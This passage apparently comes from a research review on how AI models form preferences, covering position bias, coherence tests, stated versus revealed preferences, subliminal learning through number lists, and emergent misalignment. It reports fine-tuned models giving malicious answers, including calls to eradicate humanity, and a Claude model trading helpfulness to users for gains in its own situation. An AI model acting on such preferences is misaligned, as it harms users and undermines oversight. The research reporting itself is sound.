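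In one comparison, the model chose to design an art experience about how an animal senses the world over designing a cheap water filter, even though it had described the filter as more useful in its reasoning. Anthropic also found an internal feature that responds to intellectual tasks with many parts. The feature's strength had a correlation of 0.47 with a task's Elo score.

A preference that is stable within one model may not carry over to the next. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of a later model, reports that Mythos 5 likes creative and narrative tasks more than Claude Opus 4.8 does. Mythos 5 was also somewhat more willing than earlier models to put helping a user ahead of its own circumstances.

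### The effect of position and wording

Many models tend to pick whichever option comes first, or whichever comes second. To allow for this, Wang and colleagues add a constant, α, to the formula:

P(first option) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(s_first − s_second + α)/400))

When Llama 3.3 70B chose between job tasks, its α, the advantage a task gained from being the first option, was 964 points. If the model valued two tasks equally, it would choose the first 99.6% of the time. If it valued the second task 600 points more, it would still choose the first about 89% of the time.

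That was the most extreme case. The average size of α on job tasks was 417 points for models that didn't reason first, and about 101 for those that always or sometimes did. When two options are equally valued, a model with a bias of 417 points chooses the one in its favoured position 92% of the time, and a model with a bias of 101 points does so 64% of the time. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most capable models in the study, had biases below 80 points on both questions and jobs.

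Researchers can remove much of the effect of option order from the scores, but doing so changes what the scores mean. Mazeika and colleagues asked each question with the options in both orders, so a model that always answered "A" would look the same as one with no preference. The scores describe what remains after this correction, but when a person asks the model only once, the order of the options can still affect the answer.

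Weaker models' habit of choosing by position may also explain some of the evidence that more capable models are more coherent. In the Quora experiment, the share of cycles fell as capability rose, with a correlation of −0.67, or −0.60 without the models that had a strong position bias. On job tasks, removing those models left a correlation of only −0.25, which wasn't statistically significant. Wang and colleagues prefer the full results, because a model that chooses inconsistently is incoherent whatever the reason. That is reasonable if the question is how the model behaves.

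Wording can matter even for a strong model. Anthropic asked Claude Mythos Preview to choose between an improvement in its own situation, such as having more say in its training, and being slightly helpful to someone, such as saving a user a few hours. It chose the improvement 59% of the time when the question was neutral, and apparently 83% of the time when the question began by saying that it came from Anthropic's model welfare team. When the prompt warned that training might lead models to undervalue their own welfare, the figure was apparently 91%. (At one point the system card gives the last two figures the other way round, but this order matches the results for the other models.)

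Anthropic also asked each question 30 times, varying the wording and the order of the options. Mythos Preview disagreed with its own majority answer only 8% of the time, so its answers were fairly stable under small changes, but they could shift a great deal when the prompt suggested why someone was asking. The choice was less evenly balanced when the alternative was preventing a minor harm to a user instead of being slightly helpful. In that case, Mythos Preview chose the improvement only 12% of the time.

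### Graded versions of the same option

If a model prefers A to B, it should normally also prefer an improved version of A to B. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, used this idea to test the claims of Mazeika and colleagues. They made seven versions of 100 of the original outcomes, ranging from worst to best. The versions of a recession, for example, might range from very deep to very mild. They compared every version with the same 30 other outcomes, 20 times each.

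This gives 3,000 curves for each model, each showing how often the seven versions beat one particular alternative. A curve passes if it never falls as the version improves. If the fourth version beats the alternative in 10 of 20 trials and the fifth in only 9, the curve fails, even if it rises everywhere else. These are the shares of curves that passed:

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
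| GPT-5.4-Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5-Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 60.0% | not available |

When the models chose directly between two versions of the same outcome, they picked the better one about 97% of the time on average. They made mistakes when they compared those versions with something else. Coherence didn't rise steadily with model size. GPT-5.4-Mini did better than the full GPT-5.4, and the small Llama model did about as well as GPT-5.4 with reasoning on. Reasoning improved coherence in all three GPT-5.4 models but reduced it in GLM-4.5-Hybrid.

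Ajayi and colleagues conclude that researchers should be sceptical of claims about emergent values until models score close to 100%. But their pass mark is very strict, because a model must get all six steps of a curve right to pass it. A model with an independent 95% chance of getting each step right would pass only about 74% of the curves (0.95⁶). On this rough calculation, GPT-5.4-Mini's score of 74.3% corresponds to about 95% per step, and GPT-5.4's 58.6% to about 91%.

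The test can also err in the opposite direction, because a completely flat curve passes. A model that always chose the alternative would get a perfect score, even if it ignored the differences between versions. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, but its average curves were notably flat, and with reasoning on it had the smallest share of curves with a statistically reliable trend (58%). GPT-5.4-Nano without reasoning had a reliable trend in 86% of its curves, but only 25.3% of them passed. Some of the differences in the table may therefore reflect how strongly models respond to a change rather than how coherent they are.

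Ajayi and colleagues also found less coherence on religion and personal freedom than on life and species, and suggest that models reproduce disagreements in their training data. The evidence for this explanation is thin, because religion had only one set of graded versions, while personal freedom had three, and life and species had four.

### Why the coherence tests disagree

Mazeika and colleagues looked for cycles among outcomes as different as getting a parrot and changing the law. Ajayi and colleagues compared slightly different versions of one outcome, each with the same alternative. In the earlier calculation, a model with fixed scores had a 0.2% chance of a cycle when neighbouring options were 600 points apart, and a 24% chance when they were 50 points apart. The same model could therefore look very coherent on the first test and much less coherent on the second.

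The tests also count different things, so a cycle rate below 1% doesn't contradict a pass rate of 74.3%. A cycle involves three choices, while a curve fails if it drops even slightly anywhere in seven repeated comparisons.

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, explain more directly what is stable and what isn't. They asked 12 models to choose between investments with different expected returns and risks, answering with a single token. For openly available models, they could read the internal score, u, that the model gives each possible answer. The odds of choosing A over B are

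e^((u_A − u_B)/τ)

where τ is the *temperature*, a setting that controls how random the output is. If A leads by 0.2, a model chooses it 55% of the time at a temperature of 1, 88% of the time at 0.1, and every time as the temperature approaches zero. Economists had used the same formula for human choices long before language models existed, but they have to infer the scores that researchers can read directly here.

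The models ranked investments consistently and almost always rejected one that was plainly worse than another. They were all averse to risk, though some much more than others. But moving an investment to a different position could change its score, and so could adding a third investment that was worse than one of the original two in every respect, which should not have affected the choice between them. Buchanan and Foster conclude that the order of the models' preferences is fairly stable but their strength is not, and that this instability mostly affects choices between options of nearly equal value.

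This fits the results of both coherence tests. A small shift in the scores can reverse the choice between two nearly equal outcomes, but not when one has a large lead. Ajayi and colleagues also set the temperature to zero, which turns even a tiny lead into a firm choice. When the model answers without reasoning, the ten repeats in each order should mostly give the same answer, so a slight change in a score can produce a large drop in a curve. Wang and colleagues used a temperature of 1, at which a slight lead appears as a slight preference.

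Researchers still disagree about whether larger models have more coherent preferences. Mazeika and colleagues compared a wide range of models and found a clear trend in that direction. Ajayi and colleagues doubt it, based largely on three models in the GPT-5.4 family. They suggest that training a small model to imitate a larger one may make the small one more coherent, which would weaken the connection between size and coherence. It is plausible that very small models are less coherent than large ones, and that size matters much less among models that are already capable.

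### What models report and what they do

Even coherent answers may not predict what a model does. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with medical decisions in which a model could diagnose a disease, rule it out, or defer. The researchers asked the model how probable the disease was and, separately, what it would do. From many such decisions, they inferred how much weight the model's choices seemed to give to avoiding each kind of mistake.

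Suppose that the penalty is 5 for missing a disease, 1 for a false alarm, and 0.4 for deferring. If the probability of disease is 30%, the expected penalty is 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 for diagnosing it and 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 for ruling it out, so a model with these preferences should defer. If it makes the diagnosis instead, these penalties don't describe its behaviour very well.

The researchers also asked each model what costs it would use, then checked how often its decisions matched:

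| Model | Costs the model reported | Costs inferred from its decisions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% |
| Llama-4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% |

The inferred costs have an advantage over the reported ones, because Yamin and colleagues chose them to fit the decisions. In some cases the models also deferred almost every time, a pattern that is easy to match. But the reported costs were often far from the models' behaviour, and asking about a specific patient didn't generally help. The revealed preferences also changed when the prompt included a probability for the disease. Models became more decisive, as if deferring had become more costly.

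Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, found a similar gap between the reasons models give and the choices they make. The models chose between drugs, policies or pieces of software, each rated low, medium or high on four qualities. A simple formula fitted to earlier choices predicted 80% of new ones, so the models responded to those qualities in a regular way. But the quality a model named as most important matched the one the formula identified only 61% of the time. The formula is an approximation, so some mismatches may not be the models' mistakes.

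A model's stated preferences about tasks can also fail to match its choices. Eleos AI Research, an outside group that studies AI welfare, tested two earlier versions of Claude Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic, the group found that the model's reports about which tasks it preferred were largely consistent, but that among harmless tasks they only weakly predicted its choices. The model tended to report preferring creative and complex tasks, but didn't actually choose them over concrete and simple ones. This counts against the idea that Mythos Preview is drawn to complexity, although the group tested earlier versions and may have used different tasks.

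Making a model carry out its choice removes one source of error, but the choice still may not matter to the model. In experiments with people, a real payoff encourages honest choices because people care about money. Wang and colleagues treat the task itself as the stake, which works the same way only if the model already cares which task it does. They cite Zhou and Ackerman, who tried to improve models' performance by offering them outcomes that matched their stated preferences, and found no reliable effect.

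A model's behavior when it is free to do nothing may be more informative. Eleos asked Mythos Preview to write in an upbeat corporate style, which one version had described as work it did reluctantly. The model complied without protest when instructed. When told that the user didn't care whether the work got done, it declined many of these tasks but still did other mundane ones.

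## How training produces preferences nobody specified

A preference, even a stable one, could come from almost any stage of a model's training. To find its source, researchers trace it through the training records, or change one part of the training and check whether the preference changes too. They have found three main routes. A model can inherit a preference from its training text. It can acquire one as a side effect of a reward meant for something else. It can also learn a broad rule from examples that fit a narrow one too, because its inductive biases favor the broad rule. Many real cases combine these routes.

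### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces an odd habit in unusual detail. After the company launched GPT-5.1 in late 2025, the word "goblin" became 175% more frequent in ChatGPT's responses, and "gremlin" 52% more frequent. GPT-5.4 used such words even more often. Most of them appeared when users had chosen a "Nerdy" personality, which put instructions for a playful, enthusiastic style before the conversation. Nerdy responses made up only 2.5% of the total but contained 66.7% of the goblin mentions. Per response, that is

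(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

times as many goblins as in all other responses.

The models were instructed to use playful language and told that the world is strange, which explains part of this. But OpenAI had also trained its models with a reward for the Nerdy style. When it compared outputs for the same task with and without "goblin" or "gremlin", the outputs with either word tended to get a higher score from this reward in 76.2% of the datasets.

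OpenAI gave that reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, yet the habit spread. As creature words became more common with the instructions, they increased by nearly the same proportion without them. For example, if they had risen from 1% to 3% of Nerdy responses, they might have risen from 0.01% to 0.03% of the rest. OpenAI describes a feedback loop:

1. Training rewarded a playful style.
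2. Some of the rewarded outputs contained creature words.
3. Those words became more frequent in the model's outputs.
4. OpenAI used some of these outputs as examples for further training.
5. The model then produced creature words even more readily.

GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI had started training it before finding the cause, and its training examples contained many goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. The company has since removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. It also instructed its coding tool, Codex, not to mention such creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant", according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*.

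OpenAI specified a playful style and a reward for it, but nobody asked for goblins. OpenAI doesn't explain why the reward favoured them. If a language model did the scoring, it might have associated nerdy writing with fantasy creatures because the two often appear together in text. The preference for goblins would then come partly from that text, and the reward would have amplified it.

Comparing outputs for the same task gives good evidence that the reward played a part. The evidence that reused outputs carried the habit into GPT-5.5 is less direct, because OpenAI doesn't report training the same model with and without them. It's also unclear how much of a preference this is, because a model that often uses "goblin" in metaphors might not write about goblins if given a choice of subjects.

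### Goals that depend on a colour channel

The goblin reward actually gave higher scores to the unwanted words. A reward can also produce an unintended goal without favouring it at all. In the simplest form of reward-based training, each update is

change in weights = step size × reward × (direction that makes the chosen action more likely)

The reward is a single number, so it carries no information about why the action was good. In the maze game, an agent that reached the yellow line got the same reward whether it had detected a line, something yellow, or only a bright patch in the green channel. Training strengthened the agent's reliance on whichever feature it had used.

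Ramanauskas and Şimşek traced the agents' choices largely to the colour channel the agents used, and they also found a flaw in the original experiment. The game shrank each picture from 512 × 512 pixels to 64 × 64 before the agent received it, which made the line disappear about half the time but the gem only about 20% of the time. Agents could have gone to the gem more often because it was easier to detect. When the researchers redrew the objects to remove this difference, most agents still preferred the yellow gem to the red line.

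The background also apparently influenced what the agents pursued, though it had nothing to do with the reward. With textured backgrounds, many agents preferred a green line to the yellow gem, but few preferred a red one. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suspected that the textures interfered with some colour channels more than others. When they trained new agents on plain black backgrounds, the results for red and green lines were much more alike.

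Given a direct choice between a red and a green line on a black background, the agents split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference. The agents differed only in their random seed, which also determined their training mazes.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which is visible in all three color channels. Only one of the capable agents strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. If such agents occur once in 512 runs, someone who trained 100 agents would have about an 82% chance of never seeing one. Developers of large language models can't afford to repeat a full training run even a few times, so they can't easily tell whether an odd preference is typical of their method or an accident of one run.

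### What reward models inherit

The rewards used to train language models often come from a reward model, which may have leanings of its own. Developers usually build a reward model by training an existing language model further on human choices. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026), Christian, Thompson and colleagues studied ten leading reward models, some based on Meta's Llama and others on Google's Gemma. They had each one score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

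In earlier work, a Gemma-based model had given its highest scores to versions of "Love" and a Llama-based one to versions of "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same human choices. To find out whether this was part of a wider pattern, Christian and colleagues used word lists that psychologists had compiled for two kinds of value. *Agency* covers individual achievement, with words like "success" and "skills". *Communion* covers relationships, with words like "family" and "friends". These are the average numbers of each kind among a model's ten highest-scoring tokens:

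| Base of the reward model | Communion | Agency |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 5 | 0 |
| Llama | 3.67 | 2.33 |

The ranking of words on the two lists also differed as expected, and the difference reversed when the question was about the worst thing ever.

Christian and colleagues found the same contrast in the probabilities that the original language models gave to these words. It appeared even in versions that had only been pretrained, so it didn't originate in the human choices. In all 21 pairings of a Llama model with a Gemma model, Llama leaned towards "Freedom" relative to "Love", and the gap tended to grow with model size.

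They then trained a Llama-based and a Gemma-based reward model on the same 77,000 human choices, with the same settings. The gap between the two was widest at the start, then narrowed until about a third of the way through training, where it levelled off without closing. In further runs with another dataset, roughly 100,000 choices removed most of the gap. That may not be enough in general, since reward models based on Qwen, a family of models from Alibaba, still differed from both of the others after 100,000 choices. A pair of Llama and Gemma reward models from other researchers still had a large gap after more than 630,000 choices, though their training method was designed to preserve more of the original language model.

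These leanings can influence a language model twice. Under the usual method of training with a reward model, the ideal result is

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

where β sets how strongly the reward counts. Suppose a language model is twice as likely to answer "freedom" as "love", and β is 1. A reward model that scores "freedom" one point higher would raise the ratio from 2 to about 5.4. One that scored "love" a point higher would lower it to about 0.7. The original probabilities come from the language model's own pretraining, and the reward comes partly from the pretraining of the model behind the reward model.

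This is the clearest case of inheritance, because Christian and colleagues held the later training constant and changed only the base model. But Llama and Gemma differ in architecture, size and training text. The text seems the most likely source of a preference for freedom or love, but confirming this would require pretraining the same architecture on different text. The main experiments also used single-token answers, and the gap between the models could be smaller in longer answers.

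### A preference that passes through numbers

A model can also pick up a preference from text that seems to have nothing to do with it. Cloud and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and called it *subliminal learning*. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, describe the procedure:

1. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love owls, then ask it to continue lists of numbers.
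2. They throw away any reply that contains anything except numbers in the right format.
3. They train a "student", which starts as a copy of the same model, on the remaining lists. The student never receives the instruction about owls.
4. They ask the student to name its favourite animal.

The student often names owls and may also mention them when answering everyday questions. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found a similar effect in models that process both pictures and text. The teacher and student in that study did an unrelated task with pictures and numbers.

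How well a teacher model's preference passes to a student depends on the method of *fine-tuning*, which means training an existing model further on a smaller dataset. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight. *Low-rank adaptation* (LoRA) leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a correction to each weight matrix, built by multiplying two thin matrices. The *rank* is the width of these thin matrices. For a matrix with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, full fine-tuning adjusts 16 million numbers, while LoRA with a rank of 1 adjusts 8,000. Feng and colleagues trained students on 25,800 lists from a teacher that had been told to love cats. The students named cats as their favourite 3% of the time after full fine-tuning and 87% of the time after LoRA with a rank of 1.

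Researchers disagree about what this means. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect was strongest at intermediate LoRA ranks and disappeared with full fine-tuning, and concluded that it came from peculiarities of LoRA. Feng and colleagues reply that each rank needs its own learning rate. When they tuned the learning rate separately for each rank, the effect fell steadily from rank 1 to rank 256. The effect became stronger when they penalised large changes to the weights or used more lists, and full fine-tuning could produce it, given far more data.

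These results suggest that LoRA is one of several ways to strengthen the effect. Feng and colleagues propose that all these methods favour simpler solutions, and that simpler ways of imitating the teacher's numbers express the teacher's preference more strongly. However, they chose the learning rate that produced the strongest preference in each case, so 87% is closer to the maximum than to a typical result.

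A preference acquired this way can also be very narrow. Nief and colleagues trained students on numbers from a teacher with a preference for wolves, varying the standard instructions that came before each conversation. One version told the model that it was Qwen, one told it that it was ChatGPT, and one was blank. The table shows how often the students' answers about their favourite animal mentioned wolves, using LoRA with a rank of 32:

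| Instructions in training | Tested as Qwen | Tested as ChatGPT | Tested with none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 50.4% | 19.9% | 12.9% |
| ChatGPT | 0.7% | 95.7% | 13.0% |
| None | 2.3% | 18.8% | 16.0% |

The effect was large only when the model received the same named identity in training and testing. In another test, Nief and colleagues switched on the LoRA correction only while the model processed the word "Qwen", which restored most of the effect for cats and eagles. A student model's answer can therefore depend on an instruction that doesn't mention animals, so the effect is a poor example of a stable preference.

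The signal appears to be concentrated in a small part of the data. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) tested several ways of removing it, and the best was usually to filter out the tokens at the few places where teachers with different preferences would have produced different ones. Another proposed explanation is that words and unrelated numbers share parts of the model, so making "owl" more probable also makes certain numbers more probable. Either explanation fits Cloud and colleagues' conclusion that the teacher and student must come from the same base model, since different models would link different numbers to owls. Later studies have found transfer between different base models, but it is weak when the preference is passed on only through numbers.

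The teacher doesn't have to write anything new for a preference to spread. Feng and colleagues also studied a method that selects examples from an existing collection of better and worse responses. It measures how far an instruction such as "You love owls" shifts a model towards the response already marked as better:

w = ln(odds of the better response with the instruction) − ln(odds without it)

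The odds are the probability of the better response divided by that of the worse one. If the instruction raises them from 2 to 4, w is about 0.69. A student trained only on the pairs with the highest w can acquire the preference, even though no single pair seems to be about it. A developer who used a model to choose training data could accidentally introduce a preference in much the same way.

In all these experiments, someone specified the preference only for the teacher. The student acquires it through data, and what it learns from that data depends on its own weights and on the limits training puts on changing them.

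### Narrow training and broad changes

Training a model on a narrow task can also change its behaviour much more broadly. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to write insecure code, and it began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) lists among the results answers that suggested violence as a way to make quick money and answers that called for humanity to be eradicated.

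Two control experiments help to isolate the cause. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Emergent Misalignment*, training on secure code had no such effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had requested it for educational purposes. This suggests that the model generalised from the intention the examples implied, and not just from their content.

Training a model on matters of taste can have a similar effect. In *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment*, Woodruff trained GPT-4.1 on harmless examples in which a user asked an open question about something like music or architecture and the model replied with an unpopular preference. The model then gave misaligned answers to an average of 15.9% of the questions from the original study. Training on popular preferences, expressed just as strongly, had a notably weaker effect. Woodruff got the idea from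 models that other researchers had already made misaligned, which tended to have unpopular tastes, so the link between taste and character seems to work in both directions.

These models may not have become malicious, though. Many harmful opinions are also unpopular, so a model that had learned to give unpopular answers would sometimes give harmful ones. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by asking questions whose popular answer is harmful.

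In another experiment, Owain Evans's team trained a model on 90 harmless facts about a person, such as a favourite soup and a favourite composer. The model began to identify as Adolf Hitler because the facts matched him, according to Zershaaneh Qureshi's interview with Evans. No single fact identified Hitler, but the model had learned enough about him in pretraining to connect him with the full set.

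### Why the broad solution wins

These results resemble the problem of the red square. If every training example gives bad medical advice, the examples fit the rule "give bad advice about medicine" and the rule "give bad advice" equally well. Only questions outside medicine distinguish the two. Soligo, Turner and colleagues propose that models learn the broad rule because it is easier to learn. They could train a model to misbehave only in the narrow domain, but they had to add a penalty for departing from the original model's answers. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the broad solution was also better on measures of efficiency and stability.

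Zhang and colleagues tested whether training could reach a narrower solution without a penalty. They fine-tuned a model on risky financial advice and varied how the learning rate changed during training. No run fitted the examples equally well while leaving the model clearly better behaved elsewhere. This supports the claim that the broad solution is easier to find, but they varied only the learning rate and used one model and one dataset.

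The explanation also leaves open why the broad rule should be easier to learn. "Bad advice" is a shorter description than "bad advice about medicine", but the model already gives good advice on other subjects, so changing only its medical advice might seem simpler. Pretraining may explain this. A model that has learned from stories, arguments and forum posts can already imitate many kinds of characters, and strengthening an unpleasant one may take a smaller change than building an exception for medicine. Researchers at OpenAI found internal features that fit this account. Zhang and colleagues found that a model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning predicted 20% to 50% of the variation in scores afterwards, so what the model had already learned affected where the harm appeared.

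In a 2025 talk, *Emergent Misalignment*, Evans also suggested that the effect arises because training rewards malicious behaviour in one domain and nothing in the training data pushes the model to behave well elsewhere. He reported that the effect appears in models that haven't yet been trained on human preferences, so it can't only be the result of undoing that training. Domingues and colleagues point out that researchers have tested the rival explanations on different models and datasets, so nobody can yet say which is right.

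Soligo and colleagues used a penalty to keep a change narrow, but in Feng and colleagues' experiments with hidden preferences, penalties made the unintended change stronger. One possible reason is that penalties restrict different things. A penalty on changing the model's answers to unrelated questions discourages a broad change, but a penalty on the size of the weight changes does not, and may even favour a small weight change with wide effects.

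It is also hard to tell how broad the changes are. Most studies use a few dozen questions or fewer and have a language model judge the answers, and the results depend on the questions, judge and cut-off. Domingues and colleagues built a larger test with 3,202 items covering eight kinds of behaviour, including deception, discrimination and flattery. They left out items from the same domain as the training data, and compared most of the models with controls trained on good answers to the same prompts. The controls showed almost no effect, so the harmful answers in training seem to be responsible. But models with nearly the same overall score often differed greatly in which behaviours had changed, so a single "bad character" may be too simple a description.

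Other details of the data can mislead researchers. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to reverse the misalignment almost immediately, but most of this effect turned out to depend on the length of the responses. When the researchers evened out the lengths, the models could again go back and forth between good and bad behaviour. Hidden signals from a teacher model could also affect experiments that use machine-written examples, so Zhang and colleagues trained models on answers people had written to online chemistry questions. The most downvoted answers caused more misalignment than the most upvoted ones, but even the most upvoted answers caused some.

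### Shard theory

*Shard theory* tries to explain in general how rewards turn into values. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed it in 2022 as an account of human values, and *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, summarises it. In this theory a value is a *shard*, an influence on decisions that is active in certain contexts. Suppose someone tells a joke and a friend's smile activates the joke-teller's reward system. The joke-teller's brain then strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as the decision to tell the joke or to visit the friend. After enough such episodes, the person has a "friendship shard" that favours similar plans in similar situations. When several shards are active, they compete to influence the decision.

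Reward strengthens whatever is active when it arrives, so the person comes to value friends rather than the reward itself. This could also explain why the maze reward produced agents that pursued yellow things. The theory predicts that one reward can leave a learner with several goals, each active in different circumstances.

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) describes an agent that had learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always near the top-right corner. When the researchers put the cheese elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. In 5,000 mazes where it had to choose between the two, a formula based on three features of the maze predicted its choice correctly 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese".

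One of those features was the straight-line distance to the cheese, which still made a difference after the researchers accounted for the number of steps the agent would have to walk. An agent that only weighed the effort of reaching the cheese should ignore straight-line distance, because walls can make nearby cheese a long walk away. The result makes more sense if nearby cheese activates the goal of getting it. The study concerned a fairly simple agent, so we can't infer from it how a system that makes long-term plans would behave.

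Critics dispute both the human and the machine versions of the theory. Pope and Turner argue that genes can't directly specify most values, because genes don't determine where in the brain a concept such as death will form. Opponents reply that political attitudes, many biases and patterns of brain wiring are partly heritable. Defenders answer that genes could influence these by changing how the brain learns, without specifying the values themselves. Other critics say that most of what is true in the theory had already appeared in neuroscience under different names.

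A more important objection for AI is that the theory doesn't explain how competing shards become an agent that makes coherent long-term plans. In *What should we think about shard theory*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one contributor calls the theory incomplete and worries that its assumptions may fail as systems get smarter. Another suspects that a shard capable of planning would eventually take control from the others, although some versions of the theory already allow for this.

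The theory is also little help in predicting how widely a rewarded habit will spread. OpenAI rewarded mentions of goblins only under the Nerdy instructions, but the models mentioned them elsewhere too. The students trained on numbers, by contrast, expressed a preference for wolves mostly under the instructions they had trained with. Shard theory could describe either result after the fact by calling the shard's context broad or narrow. To predict how far a habit will spread, researchers would need to know how the model represents its situation and which generalisations its training favours.
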